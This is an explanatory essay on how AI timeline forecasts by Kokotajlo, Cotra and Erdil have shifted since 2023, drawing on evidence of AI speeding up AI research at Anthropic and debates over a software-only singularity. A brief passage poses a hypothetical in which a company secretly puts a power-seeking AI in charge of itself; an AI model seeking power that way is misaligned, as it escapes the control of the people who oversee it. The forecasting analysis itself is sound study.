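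Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 its AI, Claude, was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase, and that a typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also regularly tests how much a model can speed up the code that trains a small AI. Claude Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast, while a skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic still saw large gaps in Claude's judgement about which goals to pursue.

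Research productivity rises by less than code output. Kwa assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI, and that AI had not helped with the other half. In a simple economic model, eight times as much code makes a researcher about 2.8 times (8^0.5) as productive. He lowered this to about 2.5 because AI probably helps most with less important code. If AI also needs nearly twice as many lines to do the same thing, the figure falls to about 2. By Greenblatt's formula, even a 2.8-fold gain in researcher productivity would make research as a whole only about 1.8 times as fast, because it also depends on computing power.

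Researchers' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are unreliable. In a March 2026 poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median answer was that AI let them produce about four times as much, which Anthropic thought was somewhat too high. In METR's randomised trial in early 2025, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower.

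Newer trials miss many of the people and tasks that AI helps most. METR (2026) found that more developers now refuse to do half their work without AI, even at $50 an hour, and that 30% to 50% of participants withheld some tasks because they did not want to do them without it.

Kokotajlo combined evidence of this kind at the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where he now works. In mid-2026 he estimated that AI was making coding at the leading companies twice as fast, and that the extra speed (the speedup minus one) was doubling every five months. He thought coding would have to become about 20 times as fast before a company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. At the estimated pace, reaching that threshold would take about 21 months. But his estimate of the pace relies largely on surveys of Anthropic's employees, so it would be wrong if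 their tendency to exaggerate has grown.

### Whether better software would be enough

In a software-only singularity, AI improves its own algorithms, the better AI improves them further, and progress keeps accelerating without faster growth in hardware. Kokotajlo thought this could happen, and guessed that even with hardware held fixed in Davidson's model, research would still accelerate rapidly, though somewhat less so.

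Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argued against the idea that AI will speed up AI research before compute growth slows. He wrote that real research jobs are messy, so automating them should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. Progress also needs experiments and data, which would become bottlenecks if only the supply of researchers grew. Most important improvements seem to require large-scale experiments to discover and to work only in large training runs, so software progress might slow if computing power stopped growing. Erdil thought AI could cause explosive growth, but only after it had automated much of the economy and could also expand the supply of chips and data.

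He gave about a 10% chance that within a decade algorithmic progress would become ten times faster for at least a few months in a row, while the world's computing power no more than doubled. He called his own arguments "not very strong" and said that if they failed, a software-only singularity was about as likely as not. Assuming it could happen only if they failed, these figures imply that he gave the arguments about an 80% chance of holding.

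Critics replied that AI companies would try to automate their own research before other jobs, and that they have more data and expertise for automating it. Against the bottleneck argument, they said that progress would presumably slow a great deal if everyone in AI research suddenly thought 50 times more slowly. They thought it would be an odd coincidence if researchers today worked at exactly the speed beyond which going faster stops helping.

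The available data cannot settle this question. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates how well extra research labour can substitute for computing power. In its main model, it substitutes well, so AIs doing research could keep accelerating progress on fixed hardware. In an alternative model, where experiments must grow with the leading AI systems, extra labour hardly substitutes for computing power.

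The answer therefore depends on how often researchers must test ideas at full scale. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 and has described many improvements that looked good in small experiments but not in large ones. Ho leans against a software-only singularity but gives about a 15% chance that automated research would bring five orders of magnitude of software progress in a year.

The most direct evidence so far comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which drew on confidential information from Anthropic. The company redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024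 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration.

Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, took this as strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that runaway progress would follow. A doubling without an obvious shortage of computing power rules out the strictest bottleneck theories, but not a bottleneck that starts to matter somewhat later, which Davidson had always found more plausible. Anthropic's spending on computing was also growing about fourfold a year, so its experience provides little evidence about how fast research would go if the supply of chips stopped growing.

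## How much delay to allow for, and how the three forecasts moved

Hofstadter's law says that things take longer than expected, even when one allows for that. In Habryka's dialogue, Cotra told Kokotajlo that his timetable left little room for this, and Erdil said that he and Cotra differed in much the same way. The three disagreed about how much time to allow for unforeseen delays.

### Adding years or multiplying them

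Kokotajlo thought the other two were using the law to multiply the whole forecast, whereas he would add about three years. One of them, apparently Erdil, replied that almost any forecast should be lengthened by multiplying, and that adding needed a special reason. The choice matters more for longer forecasts. Doubling Cotra's 13 years would give 26, while adding three would give 16.

Kokotajlo multiplied only the shortest AGI scenarios because he took the law to be mostly the planning fallacy, people's habit of underestimating how long their plans will take. The fallacy affects forecasters who imagine a series of steps and guess how long each will last. But nobody halves the slope of Moore's law, the long-running growth in the number of transistors on a chip, in case things take longer than expected. Kokotajlo thought the shortest scenarios were more like imagined steps and the longer ones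 more like extrapolated trends. He could easily picture AGI in 2025, about two years away, and had doubled the wait to get 2027. He was open to adding a few more years, but not 15.

The distinction is useful, but Moore's law is a favourable example because it held for decades, and many trends do not last that long. A trend in computing power also cannot show how much computing power AGI needs, so even the longer forecasts rest partly on judgement.

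Cotra put some weight on the idea that Kokotajlo could see how AGI might be built and therefore assumed it was only a few years away. She thought this reasoning was a poor guide to real events, and mentioned a post by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, about bets on self-driving cars. Someone asked why doubt should push a four-year forecast later but not a twenty-year one. Cotra answered that there are many more examples of big, difficult changes to society happening over 20 years than over four.

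Habryka also asked whether the forecasts allowed for governments or companies slowing AI down on purpose. Kokotajlo had assumed that they would delay it by no more than a year, though he hoped for several years. Cotra expected things like regulation and companies' fear of bad publicity to slow AI, as they do any important technology once more people take an interest in it. Erdil thought such factors could matter but was more concerned about factors he had missed.

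### Erdil's median world

Kokotajlo said he would change his mind if he found slower scenarios more plausible, and Erdil described one. In Erdil's median world, training runs grow to between 10^28 and 10^30 FLOP in 5 to 10 years, and then supply shortages make further growth increasingly difficult. Software keeps improving, but more slowly. AI wins a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students, in about five years. In ten years, one AI company might earn $30 billion a year. Like the technology industry of 2023, the AI industry ends up valuable but doesn't transform the economy.

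Erdil did not think 10^30 FLOP of training would be enough for AI to replace people at most tasks. Kokotajlo asked what would happen if a company in 2030 deliberately built a power-seeking AI and secretly put it in charge. Erdil expected nothing notable, because the AI would not be able to manage the company. He also thought that even a perfect computer emulation of a productive person would take a few years, perhaps a decade, to transform the economy, since people would not start using it immediately.

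The Olympiad medal came much sooner than he expected. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached a gold-medal score in July 2025, less than two years after the dialogue.

Revenue has also grown faster. In early 2025 Ryan Greenblatt pointed out that OpenAI had made $4 billion in 2024 and that AI companies' revenue was tripling each year, which would bring OpenAI to around $30 billion in 2026. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Anthropic's annualised revenue had been rising tenfold a year and had reached the $10 billion range by April 2026. Even if growth slowed to threefold a year, Anthropic's annualised revenue would pass $30 billion in the spring of 2027, more than six years ahead of Erdil's date. The company would earn that much in an actual year somewhat later, because annualised revenue projects a recent period over a full year.

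It is too early to check the part about training runs, since the largest known run is still well below 10^28 FLOP. That part also matters most for Erdil's long forecast, because AI could win medals and earn a lot of money and still stall before it could do most jobs.

In 2026 Erdil commented under the dialogue that his predictions about the rate of progress had been consistently too pessimistic because he had been hedging against scaling hitting a bottleneck. So his middle scenario already included some of his allowance for things going wrong.

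### Six stages to superintelligence

Kokotajlo then sketched a fast scenario in six stages and asked the others how likely they would think "AGI by 2027" after seeing each one happen. Their answers were:

| Stage | Date in the scenario | What happens | Kokotajlo | Cotra | Erdil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | November 2023 | Nothing yet | 50% | 20% | 6% |
| 1 | Early 2024 | A model better than GPT-4 reads screenshots and operates a mouse and keyboard | 50% | 28% | 6% |
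| 2 | Mid-2024 | Its developer turns it into a general assistant that can work in the background | 65% | 37% | 12% |
| 3 | Early 2025 | A bigger model plays board games and some video games decently on the first try | 70% | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | Mid-2025 | Millions of people treat AI as a coworker, and researchers at AI companies reportedly become twice as productive | 90% | 75% | 30% |
| 5 | Early 2026 | AI does basically all the AI research at its company while people watch | 95% | 87% | 95% |
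| 6 | Mid-2026 | Superintelligent AGI arrives | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The scenario was a thought experiment, and Kokotajlo's own median was about a year later. Cotra's answers rise fairly evenly because she found the whole story plausible and mainly doubted that each stage would come so soon.

Up to stage 4, the three would have updated by similar amounts in response to the same events. Between stages 0 and 4, Kokotajlo's odds on AGI by 2027 rise ninefold, Cotra's twelvefold and Erdil's about sevenfold. Their forecasts at stage 4 still differ widely, mainly because their initial forecasts did.

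Erdil's jump from 30% to 95% at stage 5 came from how he read the question. Kokotajlo had written that the AI was "basically doing all the work by itself", and Erdil took this to include all the work of running an AI company. He could hardly imagine an AI doing that without already being AGI. Another participant pointed out that the scenario meant only the research, with humans still managing. Erdil then said that he did not expect to see an AI that could do all the research but none of the company's other work. If he did see one, he would raise his 30% slightly or not at all.

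### How the scenario compares with what happened

In early 2025 Greenblatt judged the scenario somewhat too fast for 2024. In the first half of 2026 Kokotajlo commented that he thought the world was roughly at stage 4 of the scenario. His main reservation was that AI still did not learn continually from its work, although developers were updating their models about once a month. Another reader doubted that customer data explained much of the recent improvement, and said that AI seemed to be a trusted coworker for programmers but not for most other people. Someone else placed the world between stages 3 and 4.

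A reader noticed that if stage 4 had arrived, Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil should now hold the probabilities they had given for that case, but all three seemed to hold lower ones. Erdil no longer remembered how he had understood stage 4 in 2023, but he suspected he had imagined something more impressive, because he did not think there was a 30% chance of superintelligent AGI in the next few years. Progress by 2026 seemed to him to be at about the 75th to 80th percentile of the speed he had expected in late 2023, and he thought it would have to be beyond the 90th to justify 30%. He had warned in 2023 that the stages were too vague to judge later, and he counted that warning among the predictions that had come true.

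One commenter found that the scenario fitted events well if every interval, counted from the date of the dialogue, took 1.7 times as long. AI agents that worked in the background became a big deal in the second quarter of 2025, with OpenAI's o3 model. By the fourth quarter, the commenter felt comfortable letting AI write code without reviewing all of it. Taking the middle of each quarter in Kokotajlo's scenario, the later stages come out as follows:

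stage 4: 21 months × 1.7 = 36 months, so November 2026

stage 5: 27 months × 1.7 = 46 months, so September 2027

stage 6: 33 months × 1.7 = 56 months, so July 2028

Kokotajlo accepted the calculation but repeated that the scenario had not been his median forecast. His median would have been the same scenario stretched by another one or two years, which is close to these dates. However, the factor of 1.7 comes from only two or three loosely defined stages. The last two stages also depend on AI speeding up its own development, so they may not follow the same pattern.

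### The forecasts since 2023

All three have changed their forecasts, which are sometimes for different milestones. Kokotajlo's dates up to January 2026 are in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Milestone | Median or forecast | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil | Early 2025 | All remote jobs | 30 years away | Faster growth than expected, especially in revenue |
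| Erdil | April 2025 | All remote jobs | About 20 years away | Revenue growth that gradually slows |
| Erdil | November 2026 | Full automation | 2040 | Doubts about a software-only singularity |
| Cotra | Early 2025 | General timeline | Roughly 2030 to 2032 | AI agents improving almost twice as fast as expected |
| Kokotajlo | January 2025 | AGI | 2027 | Faster progress on benchmarks, but fewer big new models |
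| Kokotajlo | February 2025 | AGI | 2028 | The gap between benchmarks and real work |
| Kokotajlo | November 2025 | AGI | Around 2030 | Slower progress than in his group's AI 2027 scenario |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028, previously late 2029 | Faster growth in time horizons |
| Kokotajlo | August 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | End of 2028 | New estimates from coding speed and revenue |
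| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | METR's report on Anthropic |

An Automated Coder is an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. A Superhuman AI Researcher meets a higher standard, which is that a company would rather have only automated researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. The AI Futures Project uses "AGI" to mean something broader still, an AI that can match or beat the best human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work.

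Erdil's change from 40 years to 30 was fairly small, given how much faster than he expected AI's mathematical ability and revenue had grown. He explained that AI's ability to stay coherent over long tasks and act independently had improved about as fast as he had predicted, and he had expected weakness in those areas to keep AI out of ordinary jobs.

In April 2025, Erdil arrived at 20 years by extrapolating the revenue of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. He estimated that people doing remote work earn about $20 trillion a year worldwide, and used this as the revenue that would correspond to automating all of it. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing at the same percentage rate, it would get there in seven or eight years. But growth was already slowing, and Erdil thought a plausible path was for the growth rate to fall by about 30% with each doubling. Suppose revenue must double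 seven more times and the first doubling takes a year:

constant growth: 7 × 1 year = 7 years

slowing growth: 1 + 1.4 + 2.0 + 2.9 + 4.2 + 5.9 + 8.5 = about 26 years

Kokotajlo had said nobody would lower a trend's slope in case things went more slowly, but Erdil did. He had a good precedent in internet companies' revenue, which doubled every year on average in the 1990s but, after inflation, has doubled at most twice since 2000. The method's weakness is that small assumptions about the slowdown move the date by decades. Erdil's second reason for 20 years was his estimate that by then $10 trillion a year could buy about ten times the computing power of all human brains together. He gave a 30% chance that full automation would take less than ten years.

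Cotra has given less precise dates. Greenblatt wrote in early 2025 that his timelines were about halfway between her 2023 view and Kokotajlo's, using the geometric mean. Cotra said hers had become similar, perhaps a little slower, and would have matched Kokotajlo's if useful personal assistants had also arrived when she expected them. The geometric mean of Kokotajlo's 4 years and Cotra's 13 is 7.2 years, which gives early 2031 counting from the dialogue, or early 2032 counting from Greenblatt's comment. Taking the geometric mean of the time left on each forecast in early 2025 gives late 2030. Cotra's 2026 forecasts of AI's time horizon do not translate into a date for the automation of remote jobs.

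Kokotajlo's forecast has moved in both directions. His median for AGI was roughly 2070 in 2018 and 2050 in early 2020, according to the AI Futures Project, which inferred both from the chances he gave for 2040. It was 2027 from late 2022 until the beginning of 2025. He then moved it to 2028, mainly because of an argument by his colleagues Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic. They estimated when AI would master a benchmark and then how long it would take to close the gaps between the benchmark and real work. Their argument was close to Cotra's point in 2023 about getting things to work in practice. By January 2026 his median was December 2030, about three years later than in the dialogue, which is the delay he had thought Hofstadter's law might justify.

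Kokotajlo's dates started moving earlier again in April 2026. The AI Futures Project's update that month explained that AI's time horizon was growing faster than he had assumed, and he now expected it to double every 4 months instead of every 5.5. He was also so impressed by Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon an Automated Coder would need, at an 80% success rate, from three years to one. These changes moved his median for AGI about a year and a half earlier, to around mid-2029.

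The same update compared events with AI 2027, a detailed scenario that Kokotajlo's group published in April 2025. Progress seemed to be about 65% as fast as in the scenario, so each interval was taking about one and a half times as long. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) put the pace at 70% to 90%. The group therefore uses a multiplier for delay, which is consistent with what Kokotajlo said in 2023, since AI 2027 is a series of imagined steps.

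The November update was a much bigger surprise. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, estimated from METR's report on Anthropic that AI was speeding up AI progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of such a large speedup by November. All the authors now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%. These forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much, so they leave out a source of delay that Habryka had asked about in 2023.

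Some simpler methods gave similar dates. If AI research continued at its recent pace, a Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive by the end of 2027. Extending the trend in how much AI companies' employees say AI helps them gave mid-2028. But several of these methods use data from Anthropic or its employees, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. When the group kept only the runs of its main model that matched METR's estimate, the median was February 2027. But the model had given the present situation such a low probability that its forecasts may not be reliable.

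Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, agreed that timelines should get shorter but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat less than half. He worried that some people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome, even though small differences in how fast progress speeds up can lead to very different dates. He also thought much of the update was late, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described how fast they were moving.

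Kokotajlo and Erdil met again later that month on a podcast. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, gives Erdil's median for full automation as 2040. Erdil, who now works at Google DeepMind, put the chance of a software-only singularity in the next three years at 10% to 20%. He also expected that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to beat any video game on Steam, a large online game shop. That could be an easier test than the unfamiliar game he had discussed in 2023, because an AI could beat Steam games after much practice or training on similar ones.

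Kokotajlo thought AI was slightly more likely than not to fully automate AI research in 2027. By Patel's account, Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Erdil gave about 20%. Their odds therefore differed at least fourfold. When they first met, their odds had differed sixteenfold, though for a different event, AGI by 2027. Both men now agreed that their probabilities did not differ hugely.
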